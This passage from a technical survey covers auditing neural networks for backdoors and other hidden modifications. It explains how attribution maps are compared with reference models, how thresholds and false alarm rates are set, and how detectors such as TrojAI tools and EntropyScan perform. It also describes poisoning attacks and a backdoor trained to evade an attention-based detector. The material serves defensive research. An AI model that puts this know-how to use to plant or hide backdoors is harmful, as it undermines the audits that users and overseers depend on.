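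Later work has made the test look less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it resembles no other map, including the original. They also showed that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output whatever the weights above them are, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomization. When they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined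 the label, and found that both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed.

The choice of similarity measure can also change the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a smooth map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomization, even though the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped barely more than by chance.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the sanity checks necessary but not sufficient. They may not even be necessary for an audit, which compares the suspect's distance from the references with the spread among the references. A noisy method passes the sanity check but widens that spread. A method whose maps barely change may still be useful if they change even less between honest models. This may be why Guided Backpropagation, which fails the original check, detected four of Denain and Steinhardt's six backdoored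 models.

Randomizing a layer is also a far more drastic change than planting a backdoor. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes this point and calls for subtler checks. Denain and Steinhardt's counterauditing is a subtler check because it uses planted modifications instead of random weights.

### Noise from unmodified models

How much a change of seed alters explanations depends on what the seed controls. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random units at each step. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one source varied, and further pools in which all three did. They repeated this with four batch sizes on three tabular and two image datasets,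 for a total of 8,000 networks.

From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, within a tolerance of 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then compared attributions from four methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, on inputs to which two networks gave the same answer. They measured overlap as the share of the most important features that the two attributions had in common. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap, and varying everything at once gave similar results. Changing only the data order or the dropout left explanations more alike. On images, the differences between these sources of variation were small.

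An auditor who trains every reference from the same starting weights and only reshuffles the data may therefore underestimate normal variation, at least for tabular models. The study also suggests that selecting references by accuracy does not make their explanations agree, since the overlap on the image datasets was almost the same at every tolerance.

In Denain and Steinhardt's test, the auditor explains whichever answer each model gives. If one reference model classifies a picture as a backpack and another classifies it as a mailbag, their maps explain different answers, which adds noise to the comparison. Apicella and colleagues remove this noise by restricting their comparison to shared answers. The auditor could also avoid it by choosing one class for each image and explaining that class in every model.

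Some explanation methods add their own noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a model that gives a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run of SHAP, the three most important features are the amount of credit, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another run on the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account and credit history. The runs differ because computing SHAP exactly takes too much computation, so the program draws a random background sample and often a random selection of feature sets.

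Hwang and colleagues measured this on four tabular datasets and five kinds of model. They ran SHAP five times on each fixed model with different background samples of 100 records, and compared all ten pairs of runs for every test case. They also varied the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed. The results for a neural network called FT-Transformer differed greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Pairs of runs that disagree on the top feature |
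|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 42.9% |

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on Give Me Some Credit and the fourth dataset, which is of similar size. Both sources of variation can matter, so an auditor should measure them separately before deciding whether to add more SHAP runs or more reference models.

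More computation reduces the explainer's noise. On Give Me Some Credit, the three most important features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background records and in 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records reduced this rate to about zero. A shortcut that replaces the background with a few representative records also made runs agree with each other, but on Give Me Some Credit its top three features differed from those found with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

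Repetition cannot remove real differences between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these add 2 to the average squared distance between the explanations of two honest models, that explainer noise adds 8 when the auditor runs the method once, and that a modification adds 2. Averaging independent runs divides the noise by their number:

| Runs per model | Two honest models | Suspect and a reference | Ratio |
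|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |

The suspect is hard to tell from an honest model with a single run. Sixteen runs help a lot, but the ratio cannot exceed 2 however many runs are used. Using the same background sample for every model should also help, because some of the sampling error will cancel. Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM involve no random sampling, so nearly all the variation in their explanations comes from the models.

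### Choosing the probe inputs

Ordinary test images are the natural starting point because the explanations of unmodified models agree most on them. However, a subtle modification may affect the model's behavior on very few of these images.

Suppose a provider removed one of 1,000 equally frequent classes from the training data, and the auditor draws 50 test images at random. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the missing class is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Even if the sample includes one such image, and it scores 3 while the other 49 score 1, the average rises only to 1.04.

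A larger random sample does not solve this. With 3,000 images, the auditor has a 95% chance of including at least one from the missing class, but the expected number is only three, and three scores of 3 among 3,000 raise the average only to 1.002. Drawing several images from every class and averaging the scores within each class would work better, because the missing class would then have an average of 3. But the auditor would also have 1,000 averages to examine, and a few of them will be high by chance even in an honest model.

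Denain and Steinhardt's localization test shows that dilution is only part of the problem. They measured the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random image of the missing class scores higher than a random image of another class, so 0.5 is chance. They tried four attribution methods and seven layers of Caricatures on three models, each missing a different class, and only 2 of the 33 values exceeded 0.7. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out a class hardly changes a network's features, since most classes share them. The attributions may also look normal because a network trained without backpacks classifies one as something similar and highlights the same object.

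For other modifications, the choice of images matters a lot. Integrated Gradients flagged only one of the six backdoored models from random test images, but for all six it separated images with the trigger from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Denain and Steinhardt also trained a network on photographs with blurred faces. None of the five methods flagged it from random images, but all four attribution methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.76 on harmonica-class images that contained faces. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of content should therefore choose images that contain it, but this isn't possible when the trigger is unknown, so the auditor then has to search more widely.

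Random inputs, such as images of pure noise, are probably a poor choice, although they require no data and no guess about the modification. Training places few constraints on how a network handles noise, so unmodified models are likely to differ widely on these inputs, which would make a backdoor harder to detect.

Adversarial inputs are images changed slightly to push a model towards a wrong answer. They might help to find a backdoor because a backdoor makes it easier to push the model towards one particular answer, and the search for a small change may exploit this. But an adversarial image made for one model often has less effect on others, so even a suspect model without a backdoor would probably look unusual on images made to fool it.

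The same difficulty arises with inputs generated from the suspect itself, like the inverted images in Berta and colleagues' mystery-shopping study. Their great advantage is that the suspect's weights can lead the auditor to the hidden trigger. To keep the comparison fair, the auditor can treat each reference in turn as the suspect, generate inputs from it, and measure how far its explanations are from those of the other references. The resulting scores indicate what is normal for a model tested on inputs generated from it. This multiplies the computation by the number of references.

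### Matching the method to the suspicion

The following table combines these considerations. Where the last column says "reasoning", no experiment described so far has tested the combination in an audit.

| Suspected modification | Explanation | Probe inputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an added pattern | Caricatures at several layers | Ordinary test images | Experiment by Denain and Steinhardt |
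| Backdoor triggered by natural images | Attributions for one fixed class per input | Inputs generated from the suspect | Reasoning; Berta and colleagues tested such inputs with logits |
| Spurious cue | Integrated Gradients | Ordinary test images, then the same images with the suspected cue added | Experiment by Denain and Steinhardt; adding the cue did not help when every training image had carried it |
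| Missing class | Attributions for one fixed class per input, after a class-by-class accuracy test | Several test images from every class | Reasoning |
| Altered content, such as blurred faces | Any of the four attribution methods | Images with that content | Reasoning; Denain and Steinhardt showed only that such images score higher than others |
| Edited final layer | Integrated Gradients, not Caricatures | Test images from every class | Reasoning |
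| Nothing in particular | Integrated Gradients and Caricatures together | Test images from every class, plus inputs generated from the suspect | Reasoning |

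## Scoring the difference and setting a threshold

The auditor has to reduce the differences between the suspect model's explanations and the reference models' explanations to a single number, then decide how high that number must be to justify flagging the suspect.

### The anomaly score

Written as a formula, the anomaly score that Denain and Steinhardt use is, for a suspect S, references R₁ to Rₙ and one probe input x,

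score(x) = (mean of d(S, Rᵢ) over all references) / (mean of d(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) over all pairs of references)

where d is the distance between two models' explanations of x. The auditor then averages score(x) over the probe inputs.

Without the division, images on which even trusted models have very different heat maps could dominate the average. But dividing can also exaggerate small differences. If the references differ by only 0.01 on one image and the suspect differs from them by 0.06, that image scores 6. If the other 49 images each score 1, the average rises to 1.10. Using the median instead would prevent this, but it would also hide a modification that affects only a few images.

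Since their explanations are pictures, Denain and Steinhardt measure d with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Subtracting one heat map from another pixel by pixel would give a large distance if the same pattern had merely moved slightly. LPIPS instead passes both pictures through a network already trained to recognise objects, and compares the activations in several layers:

LPIPS(a, b) = Σ_ℓ (1/P_ℓ) Σ_p ‖w_ℓ ⊙ (a_ℓp − b_ℓp)‖²

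Here a_ℓp and b_ℓp are the two pictures' activations at position p of layer ℓ, scaled to unit length, and P_ℓ is the number of positions in the layer. The weights w_ℓ multiply the activations channel by channel. They come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original.

The distance therefore depends on which network LPIPS uses, and Denain and Steinhardt tried three. It also depends on the differences people notice in photographs, and a backdoor may change a heat map in other ways. Tabular data has no picture to compare, so an auditor might use the Euclidean distance between two lists of SHAP values.

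### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has three references and one probe image. The pairwise distances between the references are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.22, which average 0.22. The suspect's distances from the three references are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36, which average 0.33. The suspect's anomaly score is the ratio of these averages, 0.33 / 0.22 = 1.5.

To apply the rule that flags a model scoring above every reference, the auditor also has to score the references. Reference 1's average distance from the other two is 0.22, so it scores 1.00. References 2 and 3 score 0.95 and 1.05. The suspect scores higher than all three, so the auditor flags it.

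The references' scores come out too low if the code includes each reference's distance of zero to itself when averaging its distances. The three scores here would fall to 0.67, 0.64 and 0.70, while a new clean model at the usual distance of 0.22 would still score 1.00, and the auditor would flag it. With n references, the mistake lowers their average score to (n − 1)/n, which is 0.917 for n = 12, while a new clean model still averages about 1. Denain and Steinhardt have published their anomaly scores for every method, image and model. Before comparing a new model with these scores, an auditor should check how the code treats the zeros, or recompute the scores from the published explanations.

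Leaving out the zeros does not make the comparison completely fair, because the suspect's average covers three references while each reference's average covers only the other two. The auditor can treat all four models alike by averaging each one's distances to the other three.

| Model | Distances to the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 0.30, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.330 |
| Reference 3 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.36 | 0.273 |
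| Reference 2 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.250 |
| Reference 1 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.30 | 0.247 |

The suspect still ranks first, but this is weak evidence. If it were an honest model made in the same way as the three references, each of the four models would be equally likely to rank first, so the suspect would do so a quarter of the time. This probability is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong. With three references it cannot be lower than 1/4, even if the suspect's distances were ten times as large, because it depends only on rank.

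### The false alarm rate

The same argument works for any number of references. If an honest suspect and n references are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely, the suspect scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1). For Denain and Steinhardt's 12 references, that is 1/13, or 7.7%. The auditor needs 99 references to lower the false alarm rate to 1%.

More probe images make each model's score more precise, but the auditor is still ranking the suspect among 13 models.

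With 12 references, counting the zeros would raise the false alarm rate from 7.7% to about 33%, assuming honest models' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.083.

The 7.7% is also an average over all the sets of 12 references that the auditor might have trained. An auditor who trains one set and uses it to check many suspects may get a higher or lower rate. There is about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 references fall in the lower 80% of honest scores, in which case more than 20% of honest suspects will score above them.

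All these figures assume exchangeability, which fails if the honest provider used different data or settings from the auditor.

### When modifications are rare

The chance that a flagged model is modified depends on how common modified models are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are modified and the audit catches half of them. At a false alarm rate of 7.7%, it also flags about 76 of the 990 unmodified models. Only 5 of the 81 flagged models, or about 6%, are modified.

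The same audit would be more useful if the auditor already had good reason for suspicion. Among 1,000 models of which 200 are modified, it would flag 100 modified models and about 62 honest ones, so 62% of its flags would be correct.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% helps when modifications are rare. If the audit still caught half of the 10 modified models, it would flag those 5 and about 10 unmodified ones, so about a third of the flags would be correct. However, an audit with a stricter threshold usually catches fewer modifications.

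### How large a difference the audit can catch

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a modification of a given size. To see how power depends on the threshold, suppose that honest models' scores follow a bell curve and that a modification raises a model's score by a fixed number of standard deviations. The probability of scoring above all n references is then

∫ φ(t − δ) Φ(t)ⁿ dt

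where δ is the increase, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(t) is the share of it below t. Numerical integration gives the following results.

| Increase in score | Flagged with 12 references | Flagged with 99 references |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 8% | 1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 29% | 8% |
| 2 standard deviations | 63% | 32% |
| 3 standard deviations | 88% | 68% |
| 4 standard deviations | 98% | 91% |

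An audit with 12 references will usually miss a modification that raises the score by one standard deviation, so a clean result is good evidence only against modifications that change the explanations a lot.

The audit with 99 references catches fewer modifications because a suspect must score higher than all 99 references to be flagged, instead of all 12. The auditor could instead flag any suspect that ranks among the top 8 of the 100 models. The false alarm rate would be 8%, about the same as with 12 references, but the audit would catch about 72% of modifications that raise the score by two standard deviations, up from 63%. With more references, the auditor can locate the threshold more precisely and choose a lower false alarm rate when false accusations would be especially harmful.

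### Trying several explanations

An auditor who doesn't know what the modification is will want to try several explanation methods, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With five independent methods and 12 references, the chance that at least one flags an honest model is 1 − (12/13)⁵, or 33%. Using Denain and Steinhardt's four attribution methods and Caricatures at seven layers would make 11 tests and raise the chance to 59%. Explanations of the same model are related, so the real figures would probably be lower, but the auditor cannot assume they are as low as the 7.7% for a single test.

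The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 7.7% with five methods, each method may have a rate of only 1.5%, which requires 64 references. For an overall rate of 1%, the auditor would need 499.

Combining the methods before ranking the models is much cheaper:

1. For each method, the auditor computes the average distance of all 13 models, the suspect included, to the other 12.
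2. They convert these distances into standard deviations above or below the average of the 13, so that the methods are on the same scale.
3. They give each model its highest value from any method.
4. They flag the suspect if its highest value exceeds those of all the references.

The false alarm rate remains 1/13, because every reference has the same five chances of a high value as the suspect. The test loses some power, because a modification that appears in only one explanation has to raise that explanation's value above the highest of each reference's five values.

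The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every combination the auditor tries, including different layers, sets of probe images or versions of LPIPS. If the auditor tests ten combinations and reports only the one in which the suspect model looks worst, the correction still has to cover all ten tests.

### Thresholds from assumptions or known-bad models

The auditor can use fewer than 99 references by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. The suspect's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the references' average. In the worked example, the references scored 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the suspect's score of 1.5 gives a z-score of 11. On a bell curve with a known standard deviation, a value that high would practically never occur by chance.

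But the auditor has estimated the standard deviation from only three models. Student's t-distribution, which allows for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.5%. Even this is too low, because it treats the references' scores as independent when they share the same distances. Ranking the models assumes neither independence nor a bell curve, and gives 25%. With 12 references the uncertainty is smaller, but it still raises the cut-off for a 1% false alarm rate from 2.3 standard deviations to 2.8. Twelve models are also too few to show whether scores from honest models follow a bell curve in the far tail, where the threshold lies.

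Another approach is to train some models with known modifications and place the threshold where it best separates them from clean ones, as Berta and colleagues did with median distances. The auditor can then measure how many modified models the threshold catches, at least for modifications like the planted ones. But the threshold that maximizes Youden's J is unsuitable when modifications are rare, because J gives equal weight to catching another 5% of modified models and clearing another 5% of clean ones. If 10 models in 1,000 are modified, that equates half a modified model with about 50 clean ones.

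### Comparing the classes within one model

Some detectors need no reference models because they compare a model's classes with one another. Huang and colleagues did this with heat maps in 2019. They combined three measures of the heat maps' appearance because any single measure occasionally pointed to the wrong class. To find an outlier, they divided a class's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a class from the median. One extreme class hardly changes either median, but it could increase the standard deviation so much that the class would no longer stand out.

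They used the same cut-off of 2 for a digit classifier with 10 classes and a traffic-sign classifier with 43, although more classes give more chances of a false alarm. As a rough guide, if the combined measure followed a bell curve and the cut-off corresponded to two standard deviations, a clean model would have at least one class beyond the cut-off about 21% of the time with 10 classes and 63% with 43. The real measure may give fewer false alarms.

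*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison that uses weights instead of explanations. It is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. If a trigger works on any input, the network must treat a very wide range of features as evidence for the attacker's target class, so positive weights accumulate in that class's row of the final layer. The detector adds up the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q-test to the sums, dividing the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For row sums of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20, Q is 7/10.

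The normal size of Q depends on the architecture and the data. Reese and colleagues say that an auditor with a large collection of clean and backdoored networks can refine the test by fitting the threshold to them. An auditor can compute Q without reference models, but other models help in interpreting the result.

### Classifiers trained on labelled models

With enough examples of clean and backdoored models, an auditor can train a classifier to tell them apart. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, did this with attributions, as part of TrojAI. Their detector needs the suspect's weights and a few clean, labelled images, but not the trigger. It works as follows:

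1. For each possible class, it computes how much each neuron in the penultimate layer contributes to that class on clean images, including images the model assigns to other classes. The neurons that encode a trigger tend to contribute strongly to the attacker's target class even when the trigger is absent.
2. It ranks the neurons by this contribution and activates them artificially, starting from the top, at twice the layer's highest normal activation.
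3. It records how quickly the model's accuracy falls. In a backdoored model, activating a few neurons can have the same effect as the trigger, so accuracy drops sharply. In a clean model it usually falls more gradually.
4. A second neural network receives the resulting curves for all the classes and predicts whether the model has a backdoor. Sikka and colleagues designed it to accept any number of classes in any order.

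They trained this second network on 80% of the models in a collection, validated it on 10%, and tested it on the remaining 10%. Half the models in each collection had backdoors. The AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one.

| Collection | Models | Architectures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Traffic signs, round 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.89 |
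| Traffic signs, round 2 | 1,104 | 23 | 0.75 |
| Traffic signs, round 3, with adversarial training | 1,008 | 23 | 0.72 |

We can compare these figures with the earlier power calculations by assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. At a false alarm rate of 7.7%, an AUC of 0.95 would then mean catching about 82% of backdoored models, and an AUC of 0.72 would mean catching about 27%.

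Besides varying the architecture, the later rounds included triggers that alter the colours of the whole image and backdoors that affect only one or two classes. In round 2, a slightly different version of the detector had an AUC of 0.95 when the backdoor affected every class, but only 0.55 when it affected one. The second result is close to guessing, even though the detector was trained on hundreds of labelled models.

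A trained classifier can learn which differences matter, whereas the anomaly score counts every unusual feature equally. But the classifier needs the right examples. Reese and colleagues warn that too narrow a collection leads to overfitting, and building a diverse one takes substantial resources. The accuracy of TopoTrigger, a TrojAI detector that reconstructs possible triggers and classifies models by their properties, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

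Even the label "clean" can be misleading. TrojAI found that models trained on ordinary data often learn shortcuts that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans, and they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one. If a detector flags such a model, the labels count it as a false alarm, although the detector may have found a real weakness.

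Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find the trigger, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme. It takes far more computation than analysing weights, but it can give the auditor a trigger to test, whereas a classifier trained on weights gives only a probability. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models when sets of reference models were available, and became much less effective on large ones. Techniques developed for images often failed on text without substantial changes. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs to search.

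### Using a single reference

An auditor with only one reference model can't measure how much models without hidden changes differ from one another. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-reference detector that measures variation across images instead. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The reference is the developer's official release, and the suspect is a version that someone else has fine-tuned.

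The detector examines attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. In the first layer of the language model, it takes the weights on the patches of the image and rescales them to add up to 1. If the resulting weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, it computes

H = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

H is a form of entropy that measures how evenly the attention is spread. With four patches, H is 0.75 if each receives a quarter of the attention and 0 if one receives all of it. The detector averages H over the layer's attention heads and the words of the answer.

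Ge and colleagues computed H for 200 ordinary images in both the suspect and the reference, then measured how far each value was from the reference's median. The score is the probability that a random image's distance is larger in the suspect than in the reference, which is again an AUC. They flagged the suspect if the score was at least 0.8. They also divided the distances by the standard deviation of H across the reference's images, but this cannot affect the score, because the AUC depends only on the order of the distances.

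A high score means that the suspect's attention differs from the official model's by a lot relative to the variation between images, but not necessarily by a lot relative to the effect of honest fine-tuning. Suppose that H follows a bell curve across images with a standard deviation of 0.010, and that fine-tuning shifts it by the same amount on every image. The score reaches 0.8 when the shift is about 0.017. If honest fine-tuning typically shifts H by 0.001 and a backdoor shifts it by 0.005, the backdoored model is highly unusual, but it scores only 0.54 and passes. If honest fine-tuning on medical scans shifts H by 0.030, the honest model scores 0.97 and the auditor flags it. Testing 10,000 images instead of 200 would make both scores more precise but would not correct either mistake.

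Ge and colleagues tested the detector on models they had built, 96 with backdoors and 96 clean. They fine-tuned each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored counterpart. The detector caught 97% of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms, which suggests that honest fine-tuning of those kinds did not shift attention enough to reach the threshold. The result is less informative about fine-tuning for other purposes. Even for similar models, no false alarms in 96 tests is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if 10 models in 1,000 had backdoors, only about a quarter of the flagged models would have one.

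Weak backdoors were harder to detect. When an attack called Shadowcast poisoned 0.14% of the training examples, the average score was 0.77, below the threshold, but the backdoor worked only 16% of the time. When it poisoned 5.71%, the average score was 1.00 and the backdoor worked 94% of the time. Ge and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to keep its attention entropy close to normal. Its score fell from 0.91 to 0.81, just above the threshold, and the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 70%.

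An auditor could compute the same score for several clean fine-tunes of the official release and rank the suspect model among them to see whether its attention is unusual for a clean fine-tune.

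## Testing the audit on image classifiers with known modifications

An auditor who clears a model rarely learns whether the decision was right. A hundred models may pass an audit because they are all clean, or because the audit missed the modifications in some of them. Denain and Steinhardt's counterauditing tests an audit by planting modifications and checking whether the audit finds them.

Testing the audit on models with planted modifications measures how many of those modifications it catches. The tester also needs unmodified models that were not used as references, to measure the false alarm rate. Good results apply only to modifications similar to the planted ones.

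### The 24 modified networks

The 2022 study by Denain and Steinhardt is the most direct test of the audit. No direct replication seems to have appeared, and the closest other studies use different designs. Denain and Steinhardt compared 24 modified networks, in seven families, with their 12 ResNet-50 references, using Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Caricatures. They counted a network as detected if it outscored every reference on the 50 random test images.

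Some of the modifications are stark, meaning they lower the network's accuracy on the validation set. One is adversarial training, which usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs somewhat. Another is shape bias. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, while a network with a shape bias relies more on outlines. Both changes affect how the network processes almost every image, though neither is malicious.

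The subtly modified networks include six with backdoors, several trained on images with printed class numbers, one trained on photographs with blurred faces, and others with a missing class. Their validation accuracy is almost unchanged, except for the network with a number on every training image, which lost accuracy.

An auditor needs explanations mainly for the subtle modifications, since an accuracy test would already give some warning of the stark ones.

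### Which modifications the audit detected

| Modification | Networks detected from random test images |
|---|---|
| Stark changes, such as adversarial training and shape bias | Nearly all |
| Backdoors (six networks) | Caricatures 100%, Guided Backpropagation 67%, Grad-CAM 50%, Integrated Gradients 17% |
| Spurious cues | Integrated Gradients 100%, Caricatures 25% |
| Blurred faces | None, with any method |
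| Missing classes | None, with any method |

Caricatures did best on backdoors and poorly on spurious cues, while Integrated Gradients did the reverse. One possible reason is that a network trained to use a printed number relies less on the object, so the pixels that determine its answer change even in pictures without a number. Learning a trigger may instead change the features in the network's layers but leave the important pixels of an ordinary picture mostly the same. Denain and Steinhardt's experiment does not test this explanation, but the results are a good reason to use both methods.

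The percentages for backdoors come from only six networks. Integrated Gradients flagged one of them, which may be luck. With 12 references, an unmodified network has a 7.7% chance of being flagged, so if the chances were independent, at least one of six unmodified networks would be flagged about 38% of the time. Grad-CAM flagged three, which is harder to attribute to luck because, on the same assumption, three or more of six unmodified networks would be flagged less than 1% of the time.

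Caricatures detected all six backdoored networks, including five that Integrated Gradients missed. However, a method with a true detection rate of only 54% would still detect all six about one time in 40. If the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same method one time in 16. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer Caricatures for detecting backdoors, but the ranking could change with another set of networks.

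The zeros for blurred faces and missing classes are not completely firm either. A few became detections when Denain and Steinhardt repeated the analysis with different networks, VGG and SqueezeNet, inside LPIPS, the measure of distance between two pictures. But testing four networks (the blurred-face network and three with a missing class) with five explanation methods gives 20 combinations, and chance alone would produce one or two detections among them. A few new detections are therefore weak evidence that another distance would solve the problem. An auditor who wants to try several distances should use models with planted changes to choose between them before examining the suspect model.

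### Picking out the affected inputs

Denain and Steinhardt measured success at localization by the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random affected image has a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary images score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and three affected images score 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5. The affected image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one affected and one ordinary image, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

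Across the combinations of network and explanation, 54% of the AUROC values lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and only 31% exceeded 0.7. With only 40 images of each kind, a useless score would give an AUROC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests, so more than half of the results are indistinguishable from guessing.

Attributions on the backdoored networks were the major exception, with every AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. Integrated Gradients also scored in this range, although it had missed five of the six networks on ordinary images. For those five, evidence of the backdoor appeared in its explanations only when the images contained the trigger.

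An auditor who already has the trigger hardly needs this evidence, because they could add the trigger to ordinary images and see the prediction change without computing any explanations. The changed prediction may also account for part of the high AUROC, since each attribution map explains its own network's prediction. For a stop sign with a flower, a backdoored network's map would explain "speed limit" while the references' maps would explain "stop". Computing every map for the same class would show how much of the difference remains.

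Localization could still help an auditor who has a large collection of images and suspects that some contain a trigger. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 stored images are triggered and the AUROC is 0.94. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, the hundred or so highest-scoring images would include four or five of the ten. The auditor could look through those by hand and notice what the triggered ones have in common. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose detector uses trusted inputs instead of reference models, found that comparing the new inputs with one another improved detection. They think this is partly because triggered inputs share an internal mechanism and so form a cluster.

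However, the auditor could often find the same images by listing those that the suspect classifies differently from every reference. Explanations are worth computing only if they outperform this simpler test, and a high AUROC does not show that they do.

### Whether a map shows the trigger

An auditor who has found a suspicious image might hope an attribution map will show which part is the trigger. Researchers can test this easily because they know where they put the trigger.

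Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers with three architectures and tested seven attribution methods. Half of the networks had a single target class and a grey square as the trigger. The rest had eight target classes, each with a trigger of a different colour, shape or texture. For each attribution map, they drew a box around the most strongly highlighted region and compared it with the trigger's true position using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They also replaced the pixels inside the drawn box with those of the original photograph and recorded how often the network returned to the correct answer, which they call the recovering rate.

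A box can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a 40 by 40 box that covers a whole 20 by 20 trigger has an IoU of only 400/1,600, or 0.25, although replacing its contents removes the trigger completely. The table shows some of the ResNet-50 results, with the IoU first and the recovering rate second.

| Method | 20 by 20 trigger in a fixed corner | 60 by 60 trigger at a random position |
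|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.16, 1.00 | 0.40, 0.47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.65, 0.87 |
| Occlusion | 0.50, 0.93 | 0.11, 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.57, 0.97 | 0.43, 0.69 |

Occlusion slides a small mask across the image and measures how much hiding each region changes the output. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results. Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME alone can uncover the entire trigger, but it did not do so reliably. It had the best recovering rate for 14 of the 18 networks with eight targets, and it often covered enough of a small trigger to disable it. However, its average IoU never exceeded 0.57 on the networks with one target.

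These results look worse than the near-perfect localization in Denain and Steinhardt's test because Lin and colleagues define success differently. In one of their examples, a yellow square added to a photograph of a harvester in a field makes a network classify the image as a tench, a kind of fish. The map highlights some hay instead of the square. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure, but if the reference models' maps highlight the harvester, the suspect model's map differs greatly from theirs and the image gets a high anomaly score. A map can therefore help identify a triggered image even if it misleads anyone using it to find the trigger.

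In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 attribution methods. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on poisoned data to plant 12 backdoors, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. Four of the backdoors are triggered by small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network classify the image as a bullfrog. Four are triggered by visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture, and four by objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork.

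They used only the patches to test attribution, since a style has no particular location. For 100 images containing a patch, they measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position. They compared the results with those of an edge detector and repeated the test on a second architecture, VGG-19. Only occlusion consistently did better than the edge detector, though five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better on average.

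The two studies got different results with occlusion. Lin and colleagues found that it worked poorly for large triggers at random positions, because the mask moves in fixed steps and may never line up with the trigger. Casper and colleagues also placed their patches at random, yet occlusion was their best method. The difference is probably due partly to how the maps were scored. A correlation over all the pixels can be high for a map that roughly indicates the right area, while a box drawn around detected edges can change size a lot when the map changes slightly. The size and step of the mask also matter, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have given better results than the defaults.

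#### Searching without a triggered image

In these attribution tests, Casper and colleagues supplied images that contained the trigger. They also tested nine feature synthesis methods, which need no example of the trigger because they generate an image that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. To make a backdoored network answer "bullfrog", such a method might generate something like a smiley face. One of the nine uses synthetic images to search a collection of natural ones.

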